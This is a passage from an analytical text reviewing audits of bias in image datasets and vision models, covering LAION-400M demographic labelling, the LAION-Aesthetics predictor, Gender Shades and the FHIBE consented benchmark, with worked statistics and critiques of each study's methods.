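LAION's makers had put the share of such content in the whole dataset at under 1%. Birhane and colleagues conclude, probably rightly, that LAION's label was unreliable, but their own test was also crude. It searched for a list of sexual terms, including "hot" and "sex", using what they describe as simple string matching. If the program also matched these terms inside longer words, it would have counted every address containing "photo", "hotel" or "Essex". The percentages would then be too high, and some of the entries labelled "unlikely" would have had the right label. The pictures the team saw leave little doubt that pornography was common under these words, but the table is weak evidence of how common it was.

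Birhane and colleagues also questioned the use of CLIP to select the pairs. LAION-400M kept a pair only if CLIP scored its picture and text at 0.3 or higher. The team wrote two captions for a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. The accurate one, which called her an astronaut with the American flag, scored 0.28, so the filter would have rejected it. The sexist one, which called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit, scored 0.31 and would have been kept. The team doesn't present this example as typical, but it shows how one model's associations can influence the data for the next, a problem they call "data-incest".

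Later studies tested whether larger datasets are any better. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) summarises two of them, both by Birhane and others. One ran a hate speech classifier on samples of captions from LAION-400M and from a successor with two billion pairs. A higher percentage of captions from the larger dataset scored above the chosen threshold for hateful text. The other study tested 14 CLIP-style models on a standard set of face photographs. Models trained on the larger dataset were less likely to label people as animals. But in some large models, the probability of labelling Black and Latino men as "criminal" rose by 65% and 69%, while in some smaller models it fell. More data doesn't remove such associations by itself, but these results don't show that it always makes them worse.

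### Labelling 200 million people

Searching captions doesn't show who is in the pictures. Girrbach and colleagues tried to label every visible person in LAION-400M. They could still download 375.7 million of its pictures, and the YOLO11 detector drew 276,824,258 boxes around people (their appendix gives 267,434,822). One annotator checked 200 pictures and found that 82.5% had correct boxes, 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5% lacked a box for someone. The team then discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because programs couldn't reliably match people's judgements of gender at that size. This left 199,931,986 people in 107.5 million pictures.

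To label gender, the team ran three visual question-answering models on three million boxes. The possible answers were "female", "male", "mixed" for a box with both, and "unclear". All three models gave the same answer for about 73% of the boxes. The team took 25,000 boxes for each answer, almost all from these unanimous cases, and used most of them to train a smaller classifier, which then labelled the whole dataset. The classifier was right on 97.2% of the boxes held back for testing, but that test was easy because the three models had given the same answer for most of those boxes. On two other datasets with human labels, it scored 95% and 90%.

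The method for race was more complicated and used seven categories: Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. For each category, the team listed countries and words for ethnic groups, and collected a million boxes from pictures whose captions contained one of these terms. It kept a box only if all three models gave the race that the caption suggested, which left 33.5% of the boxes in the "Black" group but only 2.7% in the "Latino" group. The team then trained a second classifier on the remaining boxes.

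To assign countries to races, the team started from the United Nations' list of regions, then moved Iran from South Asia to the Middle East and left Afghanistan out. It calls these choices subjective. Like the face databases that Khan and Fu compared, the resulting labels encode one particular system of racial categories.

Two people then labelled 648 of the pictures to compare with the classifier's labels. The team measured agreement on race with Cohen's kappa. Like the Krippendorff's alpha that Luccioni and Rolnick used, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It averaged 0.638 between the classifier and the people, and was 0.654 between the two people.

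The classifier therefore agreed with a person about as well as another person did, which makes it good enough for counting how viewers are likely to see the people in a dataset. Agreement isn't evidence that the labels are correct for the people pictured, and a figure of 0.654 means viewers often see the same person differently. The two annotators disagreed most over who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and over who was East Asian or Southeast Asian. For gender, the classifier and the annotators never confused men with women. When a person was mostly hidden, though, the classifier sometimes guessed from clothing where the annotators answered "unclear".

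By these labels, 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. More than half are labeled "unclear" for race, and about 28% are labeled White, four times as many as the next largest group, Black.

### Crime words, relative change and PMI

Girrbach and colleagues next looked at pictures whose captions contain one of 63 crime-related words, such as "thief", "terrorist" or "arrest". They left out pictures with unclear or mixed labels and calculated the relative change in each group's share:

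$$\Delta = \frac{P(\text{group} \mid \text{crime word}) - P(\text{group})}{P(\text{group})}$$

Suppose a group appears in 10 of every 100 pictures overall, and in 15.1 of every 100 pictures with a crime word in the caption. Its relative change is 5.1/10, or +51%, which is what the team found for Black people.

Researchers often express the same comparison as pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

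$$\text{PMI}(g, w) = \ln \frac{P(g, w)}{P(g)\,P(w)} = \ln \frac{P(g \mid w)}{P(g)} = \ln(1 + \Delta)$$

For +51%, PMI is ln 1.51, or about 0.41. The table converts the team's other figures in the same way.

| Group | Relative change | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| Men | +57% | 0.45 |
| Middle Eastern | +206% | 1.12 |
| Black | +51% | 0.41 |
| Southeast Asian | +20% | 0.18 |
| Latino | +19% | 0.17 |
| South Asian | +13% | 0.12 |
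| White | −22% | −0.25 |
| East Asian | −22% | −0.25 |

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) treats increases and decreases symmetrically. Doubling gives 0.69 and halving gives −0.69, whereas the relative changes are +100% and −50%. Neither measure reflects the number of pictures, so a small group can have a high score based on only a few.

These associations are a social bias because they link some groups with crime far more often than others. But a crime word in a caption doesn't mean that the person pictured committed a crime. A caption with "arrest" may accompany a photograph of a police officer, lawyer, victim or actor. The list also includes "battery", which more often refers to a power source. These distinctions matter less for training, because CLIP learns to match a picture with its whole caption, whether or not the person pictured committed a crime.

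The figure for Middle Eastern people needs the most caution. The race classifier learned from pictures whose captions named countries such as Iraq and Syria, and many of these were probably news photographs from wars, so it may have learned to treat uniforms or headscarves as signs of being Middle Eastern. Captions for war photographs often contain words like "terrorist", so some of the 206% could come from how the classifier recognises Middle Eastern people. People could check this by labelling a random sample of the crime-word pictures without seeing the captions.

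The captions also differed in tone. A program that rates text by its emotional words classed 33% of the non-neutral captions for men as negative, compared with 21% for women and 40% for people labelled Middle Eastern.

Girrbach and colleagues used PMI for a broader search. A model wrote a description of each person, and other programs identified topics that came up unusually often for each combination of race and gender. For Middle Eastern men, the strongest topics included Islam, weapons and the military. For White women, they included pregnancy, flowers and beauty pageants. The team argues that general topics like those for White women make White people the default, while other groups stand for a region or a conflict. Some results are plainly faulty, so the method is better for suggesting associations to check than for proving them. "Java (programming language)" came up for Southeast Asians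 because of the island of Java, and nobody could explain why "volcanic eruption" came up for Black women.

### From counts to models

With labels for the whole dataset, Girrbach and colleagues could test whether models learn gender associations in proportion to how often they occur in the data. They used two word lists, the main one containing 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", that each appear in at least 100 captions.

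Each word's gender balance in the dataset is based on the captions that contain the word and whose pictures show only women or only men. The balance is the share of those captions whose pictures show women.

They then measured how strongly CLIP models trained on LAION-400M associate the word with women or men. They took a set *F* of pictures of women and a set *M* of pictures of men, and compared the vectors of all these pictures with the vector of the word *c*:

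$$d(c) = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in F} \cos(x, c) - \text{mean}_{y \in M} \cos(y, c)}{s}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the cosine similarities over all the pictures. If "nurse" had an average similarity of 0.24 with the pictures of women and 0.22 with those of men, and *s* were 0.02, its score would be 1. A negative score means that the word is closer to the pictures of men.

Finally, they plotted each word's score against its gender balance in the dataset and fitted a straight line. With pictures from LAION-400M in the sets *F* and *M*, the line accounted for 71% of the variation in scores (R²). With pictures from two other collections, it accounted for 57% and 64%. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models, but it was weaker for the second list of words, which includes more general terms such as adjectives.

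The team also tested two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. For each word, they collected up to 100 images from each version that showed exactly one person, then calculated the share of women. The straight line accounted for 64% of the variation in one version and 63% in the other.

Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results by writing that the data linearly predict 60–70% of the models' gender bias. That figure is an R², which measures how well the line predicts differences between words, not how much of the total bias came from the data. If, for every word, a generator drew women 20 percentage points less often than the dataset showed them, R² would be 100% even though the generator had added a large bias of its own. Something like this may be happening, because Stable Diffusion mostly drew men for many roles in which the dataset mostly shows women.

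The prediction for any single word is also rough. With an R² of 64%, the typical error is 60% as large as the original spread, since √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6. The straight line fits poorly for crime words alone. Nearly all of them lean towards men in both the dataset and CLIP, but the dataset hardly predicts which lean most in CLIP.

CLIP very plausibly learned the associations from LAION-400M, because it is trained to match pictures with the words that accompany them. But the correlation doesn't prove this, since the dataset and the models could also resemble each other because both reflect patterns found all over the web. The tested versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of LAION-5B, yet the counts from LAION-400M predicted their behaviour well, so a good fit doesn't require a model to have learned from the same pictures that the team counted. LAION's makers had also used OpenAI's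 CLIP to select the image-caption pairs, and CLIP may have favoured captions that fit its existing associations.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by varying the proportion of women among, say, the pictures of sailors, training a new model on each version of the dataset, and checking whether the association changed. Girrbach and colleagues suggest such tests for future work, but training CLIP from scratch is expensive.

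The study found strong racial associations in the captions, but its results on whether these pass to models in the same way were inconclusive, because most of the words appear with too few pictures of people who aren't White. Mistakes in the race labels would also tend to hide a relationship.

This is consistent with Penman and colleagues' finding that a classifier's performance need not follow the proportions in its training set, because they tested how well ImageNet classifiers recognise different kinds of the same thing. Girrbach and colleagues measured which words CLIP places near pictures of men or women, which CLIP learns directly from words and pictures that occur together. A trend across 2,261 words can also have many exceptions. An auditor can use counts to predict roughly where a CLIP-style model will have gender associations, but has to test the model to check any particular word.

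### Using models to check models

Most of these audits are partly circular because models produced both the labels and some of the evidence that the labels are correct. Relying on models also raises a moral problem, which Prabhu and Birhane acknowledge. They used gender classification from photographs to show how ImageNet represents women, although they consider it scientifically flawed and open to abuse.

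A classifier's mistakes may depend on what an auditor wants to measure. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of surgeons, of whom 400 are women, and a classifier mistakes one in five of the women for men because they wear caps and masks. The auditor will then count 320 women and report 32% instead of 40%. The classifier may still be 97% accurate overall, since surgeons are a tiny part of the data. If the auditor uses the same classifier on an image generator's pictures of surgeons, it will make the same mistake, and the generator will seem to match the data better than it does.

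This could have affected the Stable Diffusion test, because InternVL3-2B, one of the three models that helped label the gender classifier's training examples, also labelled the generated pictures. The CLIP results are less exposed, because one of the outside collections has human gender labels and the relationship remained strong there. But the gender balance of each word in the dataset still came from the classifier, so the check covers only one side of the comparison.

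Different models can also produce very different counts. Girrbach and colleagues cite an earlier machine count by Dulhanty and Wong, in which 41.6% of the faces in ImageNet's contest version appeared female. With InsightFace, the figure was about 27%. Neither team had people label a random sample of the faces, the obvious way to find out which count was closer.

The measured share of each kind of content also depends on the list of available categories. Aubin and colleagues measured the contents of MONET, their 2026 image-text dataset, with two models. People accounted for 35.3% of the content according to YOLO, which detects only 80 kinds of object, and 22.5% according to CLIP with a list of about 2,700. Aubin and colleagues consider the second figure more representative. They also used a single model to label the apparent gender, age, skin tone and cultural origin of people in about five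 million of the images. The model had to describe the visual evidence before choosing a label, and answer "unknown" if the evidence was too weak. They leave comparison with other models or human reviewers to future work.

Checking captions with a second, unrelated model is better than using one model alone. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) tested captions that a Qwen model had written for existing pictures. Another Qwen model split the captions into separate claims and checked each claim against the picture. Because a model might rate captions from its own family too favorably, they also used Google's Gemma to check the same claims. In both checks, the new captions made fewer unsupported claims than older machine-written ones. Gemma's check was not fully independent, because it covered only the claims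 Qwen had extracted.

Machine-written captions are now standard for training image generators, according to Oh and colleagues. A count of crime words in such captions partly measures how the captioning model describes people. Girrbach and colleagues used a model to describe the people in LAION-400M, and its descriptions contain crime words for at most 0.3% of them. But these words appear nearly three times as often for men as for women, and twice as often for people labelled Middle Eastern as for people labelled White. An auditor would still need the original captions to find out what web authors wrote about the same people.

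## One aesthetic filter examined by numbers and by its documents

An auditor can learn more about a dataset by combining counts of its contents with documents about how it was made. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of evidence to examine the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a model that scores how appealing a picture is. Developers use it to choose training pictures for image generators, and researchers use it to grade the generated pictures. People disagree about what makes a picture appealing, so using one score for everyone favors some tastes over others.

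### How the predictor scores a picture

Christoph Schuhmann, the German schoolteacher who founded LAION, wanted to predict how much people would say they liked a picture, on a scale from 1 to 10. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, explains that the model starts from CLIP's vector for the picture, *u*, and not from the picture itself. It then calculates

$$s = w \cdot u + b$$

where the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from fitting the formula to people's ratings. The code in IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* has five layers, like a small neural network. But the programmer switched off the steps between layers that would let a network learn anything more complicated, so the five layers amount to one weighted sum. Each number in CLIP's vector adds or subtracts a fixed amount per unit, whatever the other numbers are. Boisnard's scale from apolitical to political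 art had the same form, with weights from two phrases instead of ratings.

LAION scored 2.37 billion English-captioned pictures and published subsets by minimum score. About 1.2 billion pictures scored at least 4.5, 600 million at least 5, 12 million at least 6, and 625,000 at least 6.5. The highest threshold keeps about one picture in 3,800.

Taylor and colleagues focus on the 6.5 threshold because researchers often use the resulting subset to fine-tune generators and build new datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion Version 1*, Stable Diffusion's developers first trained that version without an aesthetic filter, then continued training on pictures that scored above 5 and met limits on size and watermarks. Pictures that scored below 6.5 may therefore still have helped train it.

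### What passes at 6.5

Taylor and colleagues took the 1.2 billion pictures that scored at least 4.5 and used PMI to find which words were unusually common in the captions of those that scored above 6.5. Of the identity words they searched for, "woman" and "women" had the highest PMI. Captions that mention men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims appeared less often than expected in the higher-scoring group.

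Some of these results come from very few pictures. Among pictures scoring above 6.5, 15,706 captions mention women, but only 102 contain "gay" or "gays", 20 mention lesbians and none contain "non-binary". The captions that mention women make up about 2.5% of the subset. The comparison also leaves out the predictor's first cut, which removed about half of the English-captioned pictures because they scored below 4.5.

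The team then scored 249,351 pictures of works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher. They were 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours, 15 photographs and four other works, all by western or Japanese artists. None came from the African, Islamic or Egyptian collections. Two printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the 177.

The museum's pictures include little modern art, so the team also scored 81,444 pictures from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly western painting.

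| Artist | Pictures | At 6.5 or above | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edouard Cortès | 214 | 208 | 7.09 |
| Antoine Blanchard | 170 | 168 | 6.94 |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 1 | 5.51 |
| Andy Warhol | 107 | 0 | 5.22 |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 0 | 5.17 |

Cortès and Blanchard painted Paris streets. Together they have 376 pictures above the threshold, and WikiArt has only 539 cityscapes above it, so the high ranking of cityscapes may be largely due to these two painters. The results also depend heavily on the threshold. The medians show that more than half of the pictures by Picasso, Warhol and Dalí would have passed the threshold of 5 that Stable Diffusion's developers used.

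### Whose ratings went into it

Taylor and colleagues carried out a trace ethnography to find out where these preferences might have come from. A trace ethnographer reconstructs what people did from the records they left online, instead of spending a long time among them as ethnographers normally do. Geiger and Ribes, for example, used edit histories to work out how Wikipedia's volunteers had blocked a vandal.

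The team read Schuhmann's announcement, the code, the sets of ratings and a research paper about one of those sets. They struggled to locate another set until they searched LAION's public chat server and found an unlisted ten-minute video in which Schuhmann explains how he built the predictor. He made the video partly to recruit volunteers, and it is much franker than a typical dataset paper. For example, he says he can no longer find some of his code.

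The predictor learned from three sets of ratings:

| Set | Pictures | Average ratings per picture | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | 210 | Users of DPChallenge, an English-language photography contest site |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 AI-generated pictures | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 pictures from LAION-5B | 1.5 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

LAION-Logos has only 15,000 images, according to Schuhmann's announcement. In the Simulacra set, the 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings. Its makers warn that the volunteers were mostly western and that their taste leans towards fantasy and the "nerdy". DPChallenge had more users, but they may not have been much more varied. In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp looked up the site's 50 most active reviewers. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the United States, Canada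 or Europe.

Schuhmann also made choices by eye. He writes that some of the more complex networks predicted the ratings with slightly less error, but that the simple model's ranking of LAION's pictures looked best "in our subjective view". In the video, he says he included each set of ratings once because of his own "subjective taste". LAION had also judged the first version of the predictor by looking at samples, and concluded that everything scoring above 5 was good.

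This is unusually direct evidence of a maker's priorities, because Schuhmann names the alternative he rejected and gives his reason. But Taylor and colleagues go too far when they say the predictor was designed to one man's taste. He chose between models with similar errors, all of which had learned from other people's ratings. Nobody has shown that the rejected networks would have scored Picasso higher.

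The documents also show that the same rating can mean different things. DPChallenge's users voted in themed contests, so a 7 for a skyline isn't equivalent to a 7 for a picture about fear. The AVA paper reports that contests on themes like fear drew lower scores, and that pictures on which voters disagreed were often unconventional. The dataset therefore includes every picture's full spread of votes. Schuhmann used only the average, which is 5.5 both for a picture with five 10s and five 1s and for one with five 5s and five 6s.

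### What neither half could show alone

An auditor with only the scores could not have learned that 18 people rated the logos, or that Schuhmann had turned down a model with less error. But someone who read only the documents would have been misled about which pictures score highly. After reading about volunteers with a taste for fantasy, they might have expected Dalí to do well, and would hardly have guessed that Hokusai would have more pictures above 6.5 than any other artist in the museum.

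The numbers and the documents together don't establish why the predictor favours realistic pictures. Taylor and colleagues suggest the reason may be that about 60% of its training pictures were photographs. But a model learns from differences between ratings. If raters gave some photographs 8 and others 3, the number of photographs doesn't teach the model to rate photographs above paintings. A more direct test would be to refit the predictor three times, leaving out a different set of ratings each time, and score the museum's pictures again. This would take little computation because the predictor is only a weighted sum.

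### Culture, medium and the museum's catalogue

Taylor and colleagues describe the museum results as an "imperial gaze" that judges art by white, western taste. They also note that the predictor seems to favour flat, figurative pictures, which might explain part of the pattern. Judging by their figures, this preference seems to explain much of it. So few pictures reached a score of 6.5 that the counts at 6 are more informative.

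| Department | Pictures | At 6 or above | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 483 (21.1%) | 5.73 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 548 (8.2%) | 5.40 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 1,240 (4.1%) | 4.93 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 435 (0.7%) | 5.06 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 15 (0.11%) | 4.56 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 12 (0.03%) | 4.72 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 3 (0.02%) | 4.65 |
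| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 7 (0.02%) | 4.29 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 | 4.71 |

European sculpture scored about as low as Egyptian art, and Greek and Roman art, which western taste has prized for centuries, has the lowest median of all. Only one of the 37,709 pictures of European sculpture and decorative arts reached 6.5. At that rate, we would expect fewer than one from the African, Islamic and Egyptian departments combined, so it is not surprising that there were none.

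The way museums photograph and catalogue their collections probably contributes. The predictor scores a photograph of a mask rather than the mask itself, and museums tend to photograph objects against a plain background, much as shops do. The catalogue separates European paintings from European sculpture but puts Islamic manuscripts in the same department as carpets and pottery, so comparing European Paintings with Islamic Art compares paintings with a mixture of object types.

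Medium can't explain everything, though. The museum's Asian department also holds Chinese landscape paintings, which are as flat as Hokusai's prints and show similar subjects, but none of them scored 6.5 or higher. The reason may be culture, or it may be faded ink and brown silk. To separate the two, an auditor could compare Chinese, Persian and European paintings matched for subject, colour and condition.

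Taylor and colleagues' other main conclusion is that the predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism. This fits the low scores for abstract art but not much else. Impressionist paintings have a slightly higher median score (5.89) than Realist ones (5.87). The museum's photographs scored lower than its European paintings, and woodblock prints with flat colours and black outlines make up a third of the works that scored above 6.5.

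Baidu's ERNIE Team (2026), in *ERNIE-Image Technical Report*, also found reason to doubt the predictor. It tends to overrate AI-generated pictures, and the team showed examples of anime and casual snapshots with excessive scores. On 1,000 pictures ranked by people trained in art, design or photography, the predictor's rankings had a correlation of only 0.29 with theirs. Baidu's own scorer reached 0.74, but Baidu designed the test, which reflects only professionals' taste. Baidu used its scorer to filter and weight the training pictures for its 2026 image generator, so aesthetic filtering has outlasted LAION's predictor at some companies.

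The predictor may simply give high scores to attractive views and portraits. Taylor and colleagues looked at 27 randomly chosen pictures from their three collections that scored above 6.5, and all showed nature, cities or people.

### Do the captions describe the pictures?

The finding about women applies only to the text accompanying the pictures, because Taylor and colleagues didn't check who was in them. Buschek and Thorp point out that website owners often write alt-text for search engines. One of their examples, "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear", doesn't indicate whether anyone is wearing the sunglasses.

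The words are also ambiguous. A search for "men" finds men's watches, and a search for "white" finds white walls. Captions that mention African people seemed to do better with the filter than captions that mention Europeans, but the word "African" can also refer to elephants. A caption with the word "gay" may be about a march or a film, and most pictures of gay people have captions that don't mention that they are gay.

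The mix of websites also changes as the threshold rises. Above 4.5, the most common sources are shops, stock-photo sites and web hosts. Above 6.5, many are sites where artists and photographers show or sell their work. Clothes shops and galleries write different captions, so a word could become rarer simply because the filter removed images from shops. Comparing captions within one website would avoid much of this problem.

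Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, summarise the caption result as if it were about images of women. Their own experiment comes closer to testing that. They used a program to edit one feature at a time in 100 photographs of faces and measured how the predictor's score changed. It rose with blond hair (a correlation of 0.37), earrings (0.34) and arched eyebrows (0.32), and fell with a moustache (−0.31). This would fit a preference for faces that look female, though Mannering and colleagues see no clear pattern. The edits may have changed more than the intended feature.

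Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested the effect of adjusting an image generator's starting noise to raise the LAION score. With SD-Turbo, one of their three generators, this increased the share of sexual pictures more for women than for men. The result is evidence from pictures that the score can affect women and men differently, but it doesn't show that the predictor selects more pictures of women from the web.

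### An audit that edits one photograph at a time

A study from August 2026 seems at first to contradict Taylor and colleagues. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tested the LAION predictor and three other scorers on 210 real photographs of faces. Xu made the skin in each photograph lighter or darker in six versions, left everything else unchanged, and calculated the change in score,

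$$\Delta_i(d) = s_i(d) - s_i(0)$$

where *d* is the change in lightness, up to 15 points either way on a 100-point scale, and *i* is the photograph.

Lightening and darkening the skin both lowered the predictor's score, by about 0.07 points, with a remaining difference of 0.03 in favour of lighter skin. A simple preference for lighter skin would have made lightening raise the score. Xu then changed the lightness of everything except the skin, which lowered the score by a similar amount, while blurring the whole picture lowered it about six times as much. Xu concludes that the predictor favours fidelity, meaning closeness to the original photograph, over any skin tone.

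Xu repeated the test with 54 faces from the image generator SDXL and got a very different result, a lean of 0.21 towards darker skin. When a program chose the highest-scoring of four candidates, its choices shifted towards darker skin by about one step on a standard six-step scale, but there was no detectable shift with real photographs. Xu argues that audits based only on synthetic faces misjudge both the size and the direction of bias.

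The warning is sound, but the evidence for it is limited. Of the 12 results Xu compared across the four scorers, only four clearly reversed between synthetic and real faces. The synthetic faces came from only nine combinations of scene and random seed, so those few scenes may explain some of the difference.

A more important limit of the design is that Xu compares each photograph only with edited versions of itself, so any advantage one person's photograph has over another's cancels out. If the predictor scored every photograph of a Black person one point lower than a comparable photograph of a white person, every Δ would stay the same. Xu acknowledges that the test covers skin lightness and not race as a category, but the study's title suggests a broader conclusion.

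| Question | Taylor and colleagues | Xu | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does gender affect the score? | Captions that mention women pass more often | Not tested | No |
| Does skin tone affect it? | Not tested, only words for groups | Editing skin either way lowers the score slightly | No |
| Does an artwork's culture affect it? | Only western and Japanese works reach 6.5 at the museum | Not tested | No |
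| What does the score mainly track? | Photorealism, along with western and male taste | Closeness to the original photograph | Yes, in interpretation |
| Do synthetic pictures mislead auditors? | Not tested, since the team scored existing pictures | Often | No |

The conflict is over what the results mean. According to Xu, the two studies agree that the predictor tracks how faithfully a picture is rendered and not the attributes of the person in it. Taylor and colleagues do call it a measure of photorealism, but they also argue that it favours pictures of women, which contradicts the claim that it doesn't track personal attributes. Photorealism is also different from fidelity, since an unedited scan of a Hokusai print is faithful to the original but not photorealistic.

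Xu's warning about synthetic pictures applies more to the evidence from Abdel Magid and colleagues, who used generated pictures, and perhaps to the evidence from Mannering and colleagues, who used a program to edit real faces. Neither study shows how the predictor scores ordinary photographs of women and men. An auditor could test this more directly with Casual Conversations, a dataset whose participants gave their own age and gender, by scoring unedited images of women and men matched for lighting and setting, then comparing the averages.

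## Accuracy-gap audits and how they differ from audits of values

An accuracy-gap audit measures whether a model makes more mistakes on some groups than on others. Such audits have changed commercial products and influenced proposed laws, while hardly any study of the values in a dataset has done so. But the auditor accepts the model's list of categories and checks only how well the model applies it.

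### Measuring the gap

The auditor first chooses the groups to compare, such as age bands or countries. Every test picture then needs two labels, one for its group and one for the right answer. These can come from official records, the people pictured or annotators. The auditor runs the model on all the pictures and, for each group *g*, divides the number of correct answers *c* by the number of pictures *n*. The accuracy gap is the difference between the best and worst groups:

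$$A_g = \frac{c_g}{n_g}, \qquad \text{gap} = \max_g A_g - \min_g A_g$$

For the school's lunch camera, with the dietitian's verdicts as the right answers, some invented results might look like this:

| Household income | Lunches | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| Middle | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| Low | 50 | 40 | 80% |

Overall accuracy is 92% despite a gap of 15 percentage points between lunches from rich and poor homes, because few of the lunches came from poor homes. By the same formula as for the hens, the gap's 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 26 points, so the school can be fairly sure that there is a gap but not whether it is small or severe. More lunches from rich homes would barely narrow the interval, but with 350 more from poor homes and the same accuracy, it would run from about 10 to 20 points.

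### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of this kind, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses whether a face is male or female. Existing face benchmarks were poorly suited to this test. In Adience, 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, and in IJB-A, only 4.4% were women with darker skin.

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru built the dataset for "Gender Shades" from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because these countries have many women in parliament and together cover a wide range of skin tones. Three annotators labelled each person's gender from the name, title and photograph. They also rated skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types, and a dermatologist made the final decision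 on skin type. Buolamwini and Gebru counted types one to three as lighter and four to six as darker.

In April and May 2017, the three products made these errors:

| | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
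| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The gap in error rates was much larger when people were split by gender and skin type together than by either alone. Microsoft's error rate was 8.1 points higher for women than for men, and 12.2 points higher for darker skin than for lighter skin. Between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men, the gap was 20.8 points. The groups are large enough that chance is a poor explanation for this last gap, which has an uncertainty interval of roughly 16 to 26 points.

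Buolamwini and Gebru call their error rate one minus the "positive predictive value", which would normally mean the share of "female" answers that were wrong. They seem to have swapped "positive predictive value" with "true positive rate", because the group figures average out to the overall error rate only if each is the share of that group that the software misclassified.

Image quality was a more serious worry, because the European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones. The pair therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else, so image quality probably doesn't explain the whole gap. However, the South African set has only about 27 lighter-skinned women, and zero errors among 27 people is compatible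 with a true error rate of up to 10%.

The audit doesn't prove that skin tone itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may correlate with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a woman, that were rare in the companies' training data. They also note that no company said whether its software was meant to detect gender identity or biological sex. An auditor can calculate an error rate without settling that question, provided there are labels to compare the software's output with.

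### What the companies changed

All three companies released new versions within seven months of receiving the results. A repeat test in August 2018, on the same portraits, found that the gap between the best and worst groups had shrunk from 21 points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 34 to 4 for Face++, and from 34 to 17 for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. The difference suggests that naming a company puts pressure on it, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos before, so they may have been improving too.

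A company could also have tuned its software to those particular portraits. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) partly rule this out in *Saving Face*. In October 2019, they tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on 1,600 pictures of 80 celebrities, with 20 people in each of the same four groups. In classifying gender, the largest accuracy gap between groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, both of which had faced a public audit by then. The gap was 19.1 points for Clarifai, which had not been publicly audited.

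The software also guessed age, and the team counted any answer within eight years as correct. Microsoft and Amazon had accuracy gaps of about 29 percentage points, and both were least accurate for darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues think companies may fix only the tasks on which somebody has publicly tested them. That is plausible, but the age result is less certain than the gender result. The lighter-skinned women were 32 years old on average and the darker-skinned men 41, and some ages may be harder for software to guess. With only 20 people per group, a few unusual faces also affect the results a great deal.

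### A benchmark that asked permission

An auditor needs pictures of people and facts about them, and the usual method was to scrape photographs and have annotators guess the facts. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes an alternative from Sony's AI research division, a benchmark called FHIBE. It contains 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Everyone pictured agreed to this use of their image and can withdraw later and keep the payment. They reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry. The team collected pronouns rather than gender because pronouns are less private.

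The median payment to the people pictured was 12 times the local minimum wage. The team spent about $308,500 on pictures and another $450,000 on checking, legal work and a data platform, or about $74 per published picture, excluding researchers' salaries. That is affordable for a test set but not for training sets with billions of pictures.

FHIBE's most useful feature for an auditor is its detailed description of each picture, which can help explain an accuracy gap as well as measure it. Face detectors found people with "she" pronouns more reliably than people with "he" pronouns, and for one detector a major reason was baldness. Software that divides a face into parts did worse on older people, largely because it was less accurate on grey and white beards. A developer who knows this can look for more pictures of grey beards instead of old people in general.

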